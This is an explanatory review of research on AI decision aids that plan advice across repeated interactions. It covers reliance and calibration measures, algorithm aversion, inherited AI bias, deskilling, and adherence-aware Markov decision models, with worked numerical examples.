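# Advice over time: how AI decision aids that plan across interactions affect human reliance

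## One suggestion at a time, or a plan for many

An AI decision aid is a computer program that recommends an answer or a course of action to a person, who then decides whether to follow it. For example, a screening tool may suggest influenza when its user suspected a cold, or an investment program may suggest selling a share. Designers leave the decision to a person partly to keep a human in control and partly in the hope that the person and the program will do better together than either would alone. This hope often fails. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to many experiments in which the pair did worse than the AI alone.

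Most research on AI decision aids looks at a single exchange, in which the AI makes a prediction and the user accepts or overrides it, according to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a paper on personalised AI advice. But many aids advise the same person again and again. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the design of Oralytics, a phone app that encourages people to brush their teeth. The trial plan allowed the app to send each user up to two messages a day for 70 days, or 140 in all. A message may help with that evening's brushing, but too many may annoy the user, who then stops responding to any of them.

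An AI decision aid needs an advice policy, a rule that determines whether to give advice in each situation and, if so, what advice to give and in what form. A one-step policy chooses each suggestion only for its immediate effect, while a planning policy chooses it for its effect on the whole series of future decisions. A planning policy must therefore account for the human state, meaning anything about the person that advice can change and that later decisions depend on, such as attention, knowledge, trust or a habit of deferring.

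### Reliance and calibration

Reliance is how much a person's decisions depend on the advice, as seen in their behaviour. Adherence is a narrower term for the probability that the person follows a given piece of advice. Trust is an attitude, and it does not always match either one. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe that someone may distrust a system and still have to use it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites a study in which radiologists thought less of identical advice when it was labelled as coming from AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance.

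To detect reliance, an experimenter has to know what the person would have decided without help. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants therefore answered first, then saw the advice, then had a chance to revise. If the first answer and the advice agree, the final answer tells the experimenter nothing, since the person may have leaned on the AI or may simply have held the same opinion. If they disagree and one of them is right, four outcomes are possible. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, set them out, following earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues:

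| First answer | Advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Under-reliance |

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is better than one's own judgment and overriding it when it is worse. Two ratios summarise it. Relative AI reliance is the proportion of times a person switches to the AI's advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the proportion of times a person keeps their first answer when it was right and the advice is wrong. An ideal user scores 1 on both, while someone who always follows the AI's advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

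People often fall far short of the ideal. In the experiment of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice in only 40.0% of trials when it came without an explanation and 37.7% when it came with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Such figures need some care, because ten of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review use an older method that counts any wrong final answer matching wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice.

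Guo and colleagues raise a deeper objection to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out right. Suppose an aid is right nine times in ten when it disagrees with its user, and nothing on the screen shows when it is wrong. It then makes sense to follow the aid every time, yet judging in hindsight would count a tenth of those decisions as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues instead define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. They compare this level with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and maximises expected payoff; a higher level is over-reliance and a lower one under-reliance. They also divide the resulting loss into a part that comes from following the AI too often or too seldom and a part, called discrimination loss, that comes from following it at a suitable rate but in the wrong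 cases. An adviser that only makes people more willing to listen could reduce the loss from following too seldom without reducing discrimination loss.

Calibration of reliance is the match between how much a person trusts or follows the aid and how often the aid is right. The idea came from research on industrial automation, where the review *Trust in automation* (2004) described trust as guiding reliance when a system is too complex to understand fully. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for studying trust while a system is running, measures calibration as an estimate of the person's trust minus an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness. A difference above a chosen threshold counts as over-trust, and one equally far below zero counts as under-trust.

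Good calibration does not guarantee appropriate reliance. If an aid is right 70% of the time and its user accepts a random 70% of its suggestions, the two rates match, but the user still accepts 70% of the wrong suggestions and rejects 30% of the right ones. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers measure both properties in largely the same way, often by counting how frequently users follow the AI. A reported gain in "calibration" may therefore reflect only a change in how often users accept suggestions.

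### The two objectives

The usual model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. For an adviser, the state can include both the current case and the person's condition, such as whether they are attentive or tired. The actions are the available suggestions, including making no suggestion. The reward might be 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a mistake. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state, so if last week's bad advice still affects what happens next, the state has to include some record of it.

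Write s for the state, a for the action and r(s, a) for the reward to expect at once. A one-step policy chooses the action that will

maximise r(s, a).

A planning policy chooses its actions so as to

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where E stands for the expected value, the sum runs over decisions t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that fixes how much the next decision counts relative to the present one. With γ = 0.9, the next decision has a weight of 0.9 and the one after it 0.81. With γ = 0, only the present term survives, and the planning objective shrinks to the one-step objective; Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook-length overview of the field, calls such an agent "myopic". Murphy also gives the discount factor a more concrete reading, with 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends after each step. A value of 0.99 then suits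 an adviser that expects about a hundred more decisions.

The adviser can rarely observe the human's state, such as their trust, directly. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, treats part of the state as hidden. The adviser keeps a probability distribution over the possible hidden states and updates it by Bayes' rule as it observes the user's behaviour. For example, three ignored prompts in a row would shift the estimate towards an inattentive user. Murphy describes exact solutions of such problems as "wildly intractable", so working systems use approximations.

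In some settings the two objectives lead to the same advice. Trella and colleagues state that, for an app that can either send a message or stay silent, sending is optimal if its immediate gain exceeds any reduction it causes in future value. When today's advice affects neither the task's future nor the person's later responses, there is no such reduction, so the one-step policy is optimal at every value of γ. This is called a contextual bandit, a problem in which each new case arrives regardless of earlier actions.

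Planning can be unnecessary even when effects carry forward. *Autoregressive Bandits* (2022) proves this for a setting where each reward depends on recent rewards through weights that are never negative. A higher reward now cannot lower later ones, so the action that is best now is also best for the total. The result would not hold with negative weights. For advice, this suggests that planning helps only when the suggestion that is most useful now leaves the task or the person in a worse position afterwards. If the most useful suggestion also does the most to earn deserved trust, an adviser that looks ahead will give the same advice as a short-sighted one.

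### What moves when decisions are "sequential"

Researchers use the word "sequential" for quite different situations. Sometimes the task changes from step to step while the person's way of responding stays fixed. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game of fighting a spreading wildfire. The system used an AI agent's scores to narrow the list of burning tiles, and the player chose which of the remaining tiles to treat. Players with this support did about 30% better than players on their own and over 2% better than the AI agent alone. Each choice affected the later course of the fire, and the designers tuned the system for the discounted total over a whole game. But their model treats the player's rule for choosing as fixed, so the system plans for changes in the fire and not for changes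 in how the player responds. Advice models with a constant adherence rate, such as the one in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022), also treat the person's way of responding as fixed.

Other models let a person's reliance change over time. In *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025), people become less willing to follow advice after receiving unnecessary help. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) treats the share of behaviour that follows the advice as a state that the adviser's messages change. Only such models can show whether planning for a person's future reliance helps, but they are also harder to test. Raees and Papangelis found that most experiments score reliance interaction by interaction and that its development over time is under-explored. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites recent reviews that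 found no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated interactions.

"Sequential" can also describe the order of events within one decision. *Thinking Twice* (2026), for example, found that people who tried a brain teaser before consulting ChatGPT outperformed those who had its help from the start. The study concerns the timing of help on one problem and involves no planning across problems.

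### An invented example with two cases

A made-up example shows how advice that helps now can hurt later. A person faces an easy case and then a hard one. Alone, the person gets the easy case right 95% of the time and the hard one 40% of the time. The advice is always right. Adherence starts at 0.9 and drops to 0.6 after needless advice, which here means any advice on the easy case.

Advice on the easy case leads to a correct decision with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.995. Adherence then falls to 0.6, so advice on the hard case leads to a correct decision with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. If the adviser stays silent on the easy case, adherence remains 0.9, and the probability of a correct decision with advice on the hard case is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94.

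| What the adviser does | Easy case | Hard case | Expected correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises both times | 0.995 | 0.76 | 1.755 |
| Stays silent, then advises | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.89 |
| Stays silent both times | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.35 |

A one-step policy gives advice on the easy case because this raises the chance of a correct decision by 0.045, from 0.95 to 0.995. But it also lowers that chance by 0.18 on the hard case, so silence is better once γ × 0.18 exceeds 0.045, or γ exceeds 0.25. If γ is the probability that the hard case comes, as in Murphy's reading of the discount factor, the adviser should stay silent unless there is at least a 75% chance that the hard case never comes. The result also holds if the person reacts much less strongly to needless advice. With both cases weighted equally, silence is better as long as such advice pushes adherence below 0.825.

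All this depends on what the adviser is rewarded for and how advice changes the person. If the adviser earns a point each time the person follows its advice, whether or not the person needed it, advising both times earns 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 points, while staying silent first and advising second earns only 0.9. Even a policy that gives full weight to the future will then advise in the easy case. If adherence instead stayed at 0.9 throughout, advising both times would yield 0.995 + 0.94 = 1.935 correct decisions, and there would be no reason to stay silent. Evaluating any planning adviser therefore requires knowing what its designers reward and what they assume, or have observed, about how advice changes the person.

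The planning policy's advantage also depends on the baseline. In the example, the policy beats constant advice and constant silence, the only two baselines in Steyvers and Mayer's simulations. But a one-step policy with a fixed penalty for speaking, anywhere between 0.045 and 0.54 of a correct decision, would do just as well. It would stay silent on the easy case, speak on the hard one, and reach the same 1.89. Trella and colleagues took a similar approach. They expected too little data from each user to fit a full MDP, so they kept a bandit algorithm and subtracted a penalty from its reward for messaging people who had recently had many messages. The foresight in such a system comes from the penalty, which its designers chose in advance. A planning policy that beats constant advice may do so only because it withholds unnecessary help. Testing whether looking ahead adds anything requires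 a comparison with a simpler rule that can also stay silent.

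## How reliance changes when the adviser does not plan

A decision aid changes its users even if it doesn't consider its effect on them. People adjust how often they follow its advice as they see it succeed and fail, and some also adopt its way of judging cases. Because these changes happen without planning, they are the baseline for evaluating any policy that plans.

Repeated advice can affect how often a person follows the aid, how well the person tells its good suggestions from its bad ones, and how well the person decides without it. Most experiments measure only one of these, and one can rise while another falls. A doctor may learn to accept every suggestion from a good program, yet be no better at spotting its mistakes and get out of practice at finding disease alone.

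### After the aid gets one wrong

The best-known claim about repeated advice is that people abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. It comes from experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who called the effect algorithm aversion. Their participants preferred not to hand a forecasting task to an algorithm they had seen err, even when they had also seen it forecast more accurately than they or another person did. The claim still appears in the review *Advice from artificial intelligence*, which states that people may turn to human advice after an AI errs, even if the AI usually does better.

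Handing over a whole task is a different decision from accepting one suggestion. Most aids let the user reject advice once and accept it later, so reliance can recover. *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) tracked reliance round by round. In a university laboratory, 176 people, mostly students, played rock–paper–scissors for money. In the main condition, 88 of them received an algorithm's advice for 50 rounds while playing against the other 88, who had none. Each round, the advised player made a first choice, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and then kept the choice or switched. Afterwards the player saw the result and what the other option would have earned.

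The algorithm looked for patterns in the opponent's earlier moves, such as a habit of repeating a winning choice. It kept learning about the opponent, but its advice policy was one-step because it had no model of the person it was advising and chose its advice to win each round, regardless of the score.

On average, reliance hardly changed. In the first 25 rounds, players rejected 49.0% of the recommendations that contradicted their first choice, and in the last 25 they rejected 51.3%. But the half of players who rejected advice less often rejected 19.8% of all recommendations, while the other half rejected 50.9%, and the gap between the two groups widened as the game went on.

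Players also responded strongly to the latest result. The table shows how often they rejected the advice on their next decision, counting only advice that contradicted their first choice.

| Result of the round | After following the advice | After rejecting the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 15.5% | 79.0% |
| Draw | 27.5% | 79.4% |
| Loss | 37.1% | 58.0% |

Some of the difference between the columns arises because most of the decisions in the right-hand column come from players who habitually reject advice. Gill and colleagues therefore also compared decisions made by the same player, and the asymmetry remained. After following advice, players treated a draw as worse than a win, but after rejecting it they were equally satisfied with either and kept rejecting advice. They kept rejecting it even after a loss, unless they could see that following the advice would have won. Players were harder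 on the algorithm than on themselves, which fits the older claim.

Other results fit this pattern less well. The more winning recommendations a player saw in the first five rounds, the less often that player rejected advice later (rank correlation −0.29). For losing recommendations, the correlation was 0.14, too weak to distinguish from zero with 88 players, but it rose to 0.30 when the count covered the first 25 rounds. Good advice thus built reliance as effectively as bad advice eroded it. The pattern also depended on the opponent. When all 176 participants had the algorithm's advice and played against a copy of the algorithm, they rejected 43.9% of recommendations, compared with 35.2% against a human. Losing after following advice also no longer predicted a rejection in the next round.

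Every adviser in that game was an algorithm, so the results cannot show whether participants would have forgiven a human adviser more easily. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, tested this. Online participants played the manager of a flood-protection organisation and forecast a river's water level ten times. Each time, they entered a forecast, saw an adviser's forecast, could revise their own, and then learned the true level. Every centimetre of error cost them tokens that were worth money. All participants saw the same advice, but the experimenters told 42 that it came from an algorithm and 45 that it came from a human expert. The first piece of advice was deliberately bad, and following it cost 30% of the starting tokens. The other nine were good.

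The experimenters measured reliance as weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from their first forecast divided by the distance between that forecast and the adviser's. Someone who first predicts 200 cm, sees advice of 240 cm and settles on 210 cm has a weight of advice of 0.25.

After the bad forecast, the weight given to the algorithm changed by almost the same amount as the weight given to the expert. The estimated difference was 0.007 in one analysis and −0.076 in another that adjusted for participants' initial expectations. Between the second forecast and the tenth, the weight rose by about 0.3 more for the algorithm than for the expert, a large difference given that the average weight over the whole experiment was 0.36.

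This is weak evidence against algorithm aversion. The first estimate, from 84 usable observations, has a standard error of 0.137, so the data are compatible with a true extra drop of 0.2 for the algorithm. The later rise is estimated from only 76 people and is significant at the 5% level in just one of the two analyses. Participants may also have reacted less to the first error because the display showed the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, which made one bad forecast look like an exception. Earlier findings are also mixed. According to Gill and colleagues, Prahl and Van Swol (2017) found that people cut the weight they gave an algorithm's advice more sharply than a human's after a poor round, while several other experiments found that reliance grew as people saw accurate predictions.

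The safest conclusion is that people rely more on an adviser when it performs well and less when it performs poorly, and that one visible error does not necessarily end their reliance. When good advice makes users more attentive to later advice, planning adds little. Helping the user now conflicts with keeping their attention mainly when the adviser is unsure. An uncertain recommendation may be slightly better than the user's own guess, but if it visibly fails, the user may give later advice less attention. Some aids try to manage this loss by adapting to an estimate of the user's trust.

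### Learning which suggestions to follow

Greater reliance is a gain only if the additional advice people follow is good. In the flood experiment it was, because every forecast after the first was accurate. But without a second bad forecast, the experiment could not show whether participants had learned to judge the advice or had simply become more compliant.

The rock–paper–scissors results allow a rough check of whether players were good at choosing which advice to follow. Gill and colleagues report that consistently accepting the advice raised a player's chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2% and cut the chance of losing from 35.3% to 30.6%. With two points for a win and one for a draw, a player would score about 47.8 points over 50 rounds without the advice and 52.3 with it. A player who accepted a random half of the contradicting recommendations would score about 50.0. The real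 players rejected about half of them and averaged 50.13. If the reported rates hold for players in general, there is little sign that they accepted the better recommendations. They changed how much advice they followed after wins and losses, but this did not make them noticeably more selective.

They may have had little chance to do better. The advice shifted the odds of winning by only a few percentage points, so a single loss was very weak evidence about its quality, and the screen did not show when the algorithm was more or less confident. Many aids, however, show a confidence figure with each prediction, and a user might learn from experience how reliable that figure is.

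*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies how fast this can happen in yes-or-no decisions. In each case, the person first forms a confidence h that the answer is yes, then sees the AI's confidence b in the same answer, then decides. Afterwards the person learns the true answer whichever way they decided, an assumption known as full feedback. This assumption suits a doctor who starts antibiotics before the laboratory results arrive, but not a bank, which never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

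The best decision rule gives a yes or a no for every combination of h and b. Someone who does not yet know the rule will lose something on average whenever they depart from it, and the total expected loss over T cases is called the regret. Let |H| be the number of levels in which the person's confidence comes and |B| the number of levels in the AI's. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that, for any method of learning, there are situations in which regret grows at least in proportion to

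√( |H| × |B| × T ).

The loss per case then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. It also shrinks more slowly when the confidence scales are finer. Four levels of human confidence and 13 of AI confidence make 52 combinations, and in the worst case nothing learned from one combination applies to the others.

The task becomes easier if the two confidences are aligned. Perfect alignment means that when both confidences are at least as high in one group of cases as in another, the chance that the answer is yes is at least as high too. Suppose both kinds of mistake are equally costly, so that the person should choose yes whenever its probability is above one half. Under alignment, at any fixed level of h, this probability can only stay level or rise as b rises, so it passes one half at most once. The person then needs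 only one cut-off for each level of their own confidence. A user who leans towards no, for instance, might learn to switch to yes only when the AI's confidence exceeds 80%. In the example, four cut-offs replace 52 separate lessons. An algorithm that uses this structure keeps regret from growing faster than

√( |H| × T × log T ),

where the number of AI confidence levels no longer appears.

Alignment is different from the calibration of the AI's confidence. When a calibrated AI reports 70% confidence, it is right in 70% of all such cases. But users also have their own knowledge, and among the cases where a user leans towards no, the AI may be right at a very different rate. In earlier work, Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez showed that a rational person who puts more trust in a calibrated AI's more confident predictions may never reach the best decisions. A designer can therefore make the aid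 easier to learn by adjusting its confidence to fit the user's, which requires data on the user's confidence but no planning across decisions.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the theory on records from two earlier experiments, one with 703 people playing a card game and another with 471 people judging paintings, sarcasm, photographs of cities and people's incomes. None of the data showed perfect alignment, but algorithms that assumed a single cut-off still learned with less regret than one that treated each combination separately. The exception was the income task, where the chance of a yes did not rise steadily with the AI's confidence.

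The learners in these tests were algorithms run on old decisions in shuffled order, so the results do not show how quickly people learn. An algorithm records every past case exactly, whereas the rock–paper–scissors players reacted strongly to the most recent one. The theory also assumes that the AI and its alignment with the person stay fixed. If past advice gradually changes how the person sees a new case before getting advice on it, the meaning of h changes and the cut-offs learned earlier may no longer be right.

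### Errors that pass from the aid to the person

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found such a change. Their participants saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad. A first group of 50 people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers amplified this slight bias, choosing "more sad" 65% of the time. New participants then judged 300 sets. For each, they gave an answer, saw the network's, and could change their own.

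Participants came to anticipate the network's bias in their first answers, which they gave before seeing any advice on the set. They chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the network, 50.7% in the first block of trials with it, and 61.4% in the last block. Bias did not grow among other participants who saw answers from people instead, but those people were also less biased than the network, so that comparison alone is hard to interpret. In a further condition, the experimenters presented the network's answers as a person's. Bias grew less than it did under the AI label, so part of the effect came from the belief that the adviser was an AI.

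The same kind of learning can be useful. Glickman and Sharot report that working with an accurate AI improved people's judgments. An aid that does not plan can therefore teach people to judge better or worse, depending on what it gets right.

In the face experiment the network stayed available throughout, but in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) removed the aid partway through. Participants in a simulated medical task first classified samples with a biased AI's suggestions and then without them, and they kept making the AI's errors in the second phase. A control group that had worked unaided from the start did not show this pattern.

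Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, repeated the test with 86 medical students, half of them randomly assigned to work with an AI. The students used a simple rule to diagnose an invented disease from images of dark and light cells. In one version, a sample with more dark cells than light was positive. In the first phase, the AI labelled 50 of the 60 samples correctly but mislabelled all ten samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Nobody received feedback on their answers. In the second phase, both groups classified 25 new samples alone. The AI group made more errors than the control group on the 40/60 samples in both phases.

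These participants had a clear rule and had shown in practice trials that they could apply it. Yet after using an aid that was right five times out of six, they did worse on one kind of case than if they had never used it. A study that measured only overall accuracy during the assisted phase could miss this, since the aid was right about all the other samples. The experiments do not show how long the errors last, because the unaided phase was part of the same session and contained only 25 samples.

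### Attempts to prevent inherited errors

If people copy an aid's errors because they assume it is right, a warning should help. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments with the same invented disease. In the first, 175 students received one of three introductions to the AI. One group learned that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third received no figure. The AI was then wrong about all 40/60 samples, as before.

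The warning seemed to work while the AI was in use. In the second half of the assisted phase, the uninformed group made more errors on the 40/60 samples than in the first half, and significantly more than the group with the 20% warning, which stayed cautious. But after the AI was removed, the three groups did not differ significantly. The same was true for new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. The uninformed group classified 54% of these in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 45% and 46% in the other two groups. Random guessing would give 50%.

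In the first experiment, a warning made people less likely to follow bad advice, but the results do not show that it protected their unaided judgment. One reason may be that there were fewer errors left to prevent, since the uninformed group's errors fell sharply as soon as the suggestions stopped. The experiment also had no group that worked alone throughout, so it cannot show how many of the remaining errors the AI caused.

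In the second experiment, with 198 participants, Vicente and Matute found that a more general warning about AI errors and biases did reduce the errors people adopted from the AI. The third experiment added a group that never had the AI's help. The warning gave some protection, but people who had worked with the AI still made more errors than those who had not. Overall, warnings seem to be a partial remedy, but the evidence about what happens after the aid is removed is uneven.

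After the first experiment, participants estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The true figure was 16.7%. The uninformed group came closest, with an average estimate of 22.3%, while the group that had read the 20% warning guessed 27.3%. Yet the uninformed group also followed the AI's bad advice most. Their more accurate estimate of the overall error rate did not help them, because the AI's errors all fell on one kind of sample and they needed to know which kind.

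Making people think before they see the advice is a stronger measure than a warning. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and a common form requires users to commit to an answer first. Cognitive forcing has reduced over-reliance in some experiments, but *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients in which three such measures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. Committing to an answer first also did not protect participants in the face experiment, whose first answers became biased.

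### Unaided skill after routine use

An accurate aid can also weaken unaided judgment if people stop practising what it does for them. This is harder to study than inherited error because skill may fade over months. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, observes that the few experiments that run beyond a single session mostly test whether people rely on the AI appropriately over time, which leaves open whether they can still reason without it. de Jong adds that using software to prompt reflection, as a remedy, could cause the same problem, because a professional who reflects only when prompted may lose the habit of doing so unprompted.

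The most discussed evidence from practice comes from four centres in Poland that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps during bowel examinations. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that doctors carried out without the AI in the periods before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

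If the AI caused this drop, the harm is considerable, about a fifth of the earlier detection rate. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who worked without AI over the same period, so other changes at the centres around that time, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, could have contributed. The detection rate also depends on how many patients have adenomas, so it can fall even if the doctors' skill stays the same.

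The figures also do not separate lost skill from lower effort. Doctors used to working with the AI may search less carefully without it, and that might be quicker to correct than a loss of skill. The net effect on patients also depends on how many additional adenomas doctors find with the AI and how often they have to work without it. A stronger test would randomly assign some centres to introduce the AI and others to delay it, then compare unaided detection at both over the same months.

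## Advice adjusted to what people will follow

In the rock–paper–scissors experiment, a player who rejected good advice could lose only the current round. Partial adherence can do more damage in a task with connected steps, because someone who follows the first step of a plan but not the second may end up worse off than someone who never saw the plan.

Designers tend to compute advice as if people will follow it fully. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) in which merchants overrode a decision tool 71% of the time, reducing profitability by 5.8%. They also cite the World Health Organization, which notes that long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness can be as low as 50%.

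### Half of a good plan

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet illustrate the problem with a small example, which they suggest reading as a doctor's choice about a new treatment. The doctor usually prescribes an established treatment, and the patient recovers. The new treatment is slightly better at first, but it needs a follow-up step where the doctor's usual choice is wrong. The early benefit is worth 0.1. After that, each period is worth 1 if the patient recovers and −1 if the follow-up goes wrong.

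The best plan is to prescribe the new treatment and then choose the right follow-up. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.5 and the doctor follows each recommendation half the time and otherwise reverts to habit.

| What happens | Discounted value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| New treatment, right follow-up | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| New treatment, wrong follow-up | −0.45 | 0.25 |

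The expected value is 0.275, compared with 0.50 if the doctor received no advice. The plan gains 0.05 over the usual treatment when the follow-up goes right and loses 0.95 when it goes wrong, so it helps only if the doctor follows advice more than 95% of the time. Taking a longer view raises that threshold, because the harm from a wrong follow-up lasts while the early benefit comes once. With γ = 0.99, the doctor would have to follow more than 99.9% of recommendations.

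Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, there are tasks in which recommending the optimal policy leaves the person worse off than no advice, by an arbitrarily large margin.

Partial adherence can also help. In a second version of the example, the doctor's habit at the follow-up step is better than the algorithm's recommendation. With γ = 0.5, following advice half the time yields 0.775, compared with 0.55 for the algorithm's plan alone and 0.50 for the doctor's habits alone. This can happen only if the algorithm's plan is not optimal.

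### Planning for partial adherence

The remedy that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet propose is to put the person's adherence into the calculation. Their adherence-aware MDP starts from a baseline policy, which describes what the person does without advice, and an adherence level θ between 0 and 1. The person's actual behaviour is a mixture of the recommended policy and the baseline:

π(actual) = θ × π(recommended) + (1 − θ) × π(baseline).

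The adviser looks for the recommendation that gives this mixture the highest discounted total reward. Write V(s) for the best total obtainable from state s, b for the person's habitual action there, and s′ for the next state. Then

V(s) = maxₐ { θ [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′ | s, a)] + (1 − θ) [r(s, b) + γ E V(s′ | s, b)] }.

The recommendation does not affect the second bracket, which covers the case where the person follows habit instead of the advice. But V also includes the risk that the person will follow habit in later states, so the adviser has a reason to keep them away from states where habit is dangerous. The equation has the same form as an ordinary MDP's, so standard methods solve it.

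As θ falls from 1, the best recommendation stays the same at first and then changes in jumps. In the doctor's case with γ = 0.5, the adviser should recommend the new treatment when θ is above 0.95 and the usual one when it is below. If recommending the person's habits is best at some level of adherence, it is also best at every lower level. In the model, adjusted advice can never do worse than no advice, because the adviser can always recommend what the person would do anyway.

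The adjustment matters only when one decision affects the next. If actions do not influence which state follows, as when a doctor sees a series of unrelated patients, the best decision is also the best advice at every adherence level θ. Low adherence then only reduces the benefit of the advice.

Advice based on a single adherence rate, θ, suits several kinds of user. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that it is optimal for someone who decides at random each time whether to follow it, with θ as the average probability. It is also the best safeguard against someone who follows with a probability of at least θ but otherwise deviates in the most damaging way. If a designer knows only a range for θ, planning for the lowest value gives the best guaranteed result. The problem is much harder when a user will accept only a limited number of changes to current practice. Even a close estimate of a given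 plan's worst outcome is then computationally intractable.

To measure the benefit of the adjustment, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet simulated a drug-dosage problem with five levels of illness and a risk of death. Lower doses are less invasive and have a higher immediate reward. The optimal policy is a low dose in the two mildest states and a high dose in the other three. The table shows how much is lost by recommending this policy without regard to adherence instead of making the adjusted recommendation.

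| Dose given out of habit | Largest loss | Optimal policy remains the best advice if θ is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Always low | 6.52% | 0.82 |
| Always medium | 0.97% | 0.51 |
| Always high | About 0% | 0.20 |

In a second simulation, about when to repair a machine, the largest loss was 13.3% when the operator's habit was never to repair it and 4.0% when the habit was to repair it once it broke. The adjustment therefore helps most where habits are risky, and a designer may need to know those habits as well as how often people follow advice. People in these simulations behave exactly as the model assumes, so the figures show only what the adjustment could gain under ideal conditions.

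### Learning a person's adherence

In practice, an adviser starts without knowing θ. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) models an adviser that learns θ from data. Adherence can differ by state and by recommended action, and the adviser can also defer, which means giving no advice and leaving the person to act from habit.

The two models differ in what happens after a person rejects advice. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, the person falls back on habit, which may lead to the recommended action anyway, while in Chen and colleagues' model the person picks some other action. Suppose a player would make the right move 95% of the time unaided and follows advice 90% of the time. In the first model, advising the right move raises its probability to 99.5%. In the second, the same advice lowers the probability to 90%, so the adviser should stay silent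 even if giving advice has no penalty. Neither paper tests which model better describes how people behave.

Chen and colleagues also want advice to be rare because constant advice annoys people. They subtract a penalty β from the reward each time the adviser gives advice. They prove that the adviser then gives advice only when doing so, and advising as well as possible from then on, is worth at least β more than leaving the person alone for the rest of the task. A user who finds β hard to judge can instead set an average number of suggestions per game.

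Their first algorithm, UCB-AD, applies when the adviser knows the task and the person's habits but not the person's adherence. It begins by assuming that the person follows everything, computes the best advice on that assumption, plays one game, and lowers its estimates where the person did not follow. Since higher adherence can only raise the best achievable total, starting too high makes the algorithm try advice that might turn out to be valuable. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in a game and ε the acceptable shortfall from the best total. With high probability, the number of games in which the advice falls short by more than ε is, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, at most

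H² × S² × A / ε².

A comparable general-purpose algorithm has H³ in place of H². The second algorithm, RFE-β, applies when the adviser has no prior information. It first explores the task without aiming for reward, then computes good advice for every value of β, so a user can decide later how often the adviser should give advice. Its guarantee requires more exploration, proportional to H⁵SA/ε².

Chen and colleagues tested the algorithms on simulated players in two games, a driving game and a version of Flappy Bird. In the latter, a bird crosses a 7-by-20 grid, collecting stars and avoiding walls. One simulated player was greedy and went for stars, while the other was cautious and concentrated on avoiding walls. Both followed advice to make the most abrupt move 70% of the time and most other advice 90% of the time. UCB-AD lost less reward while learning than a leading general-purpose algorithm.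 With β = 0.3, the learned policy advised the greedy player mainly in the parts of the map with walls and the cautious player mainly in the parts with stars, so each received help where their own play was weakest.

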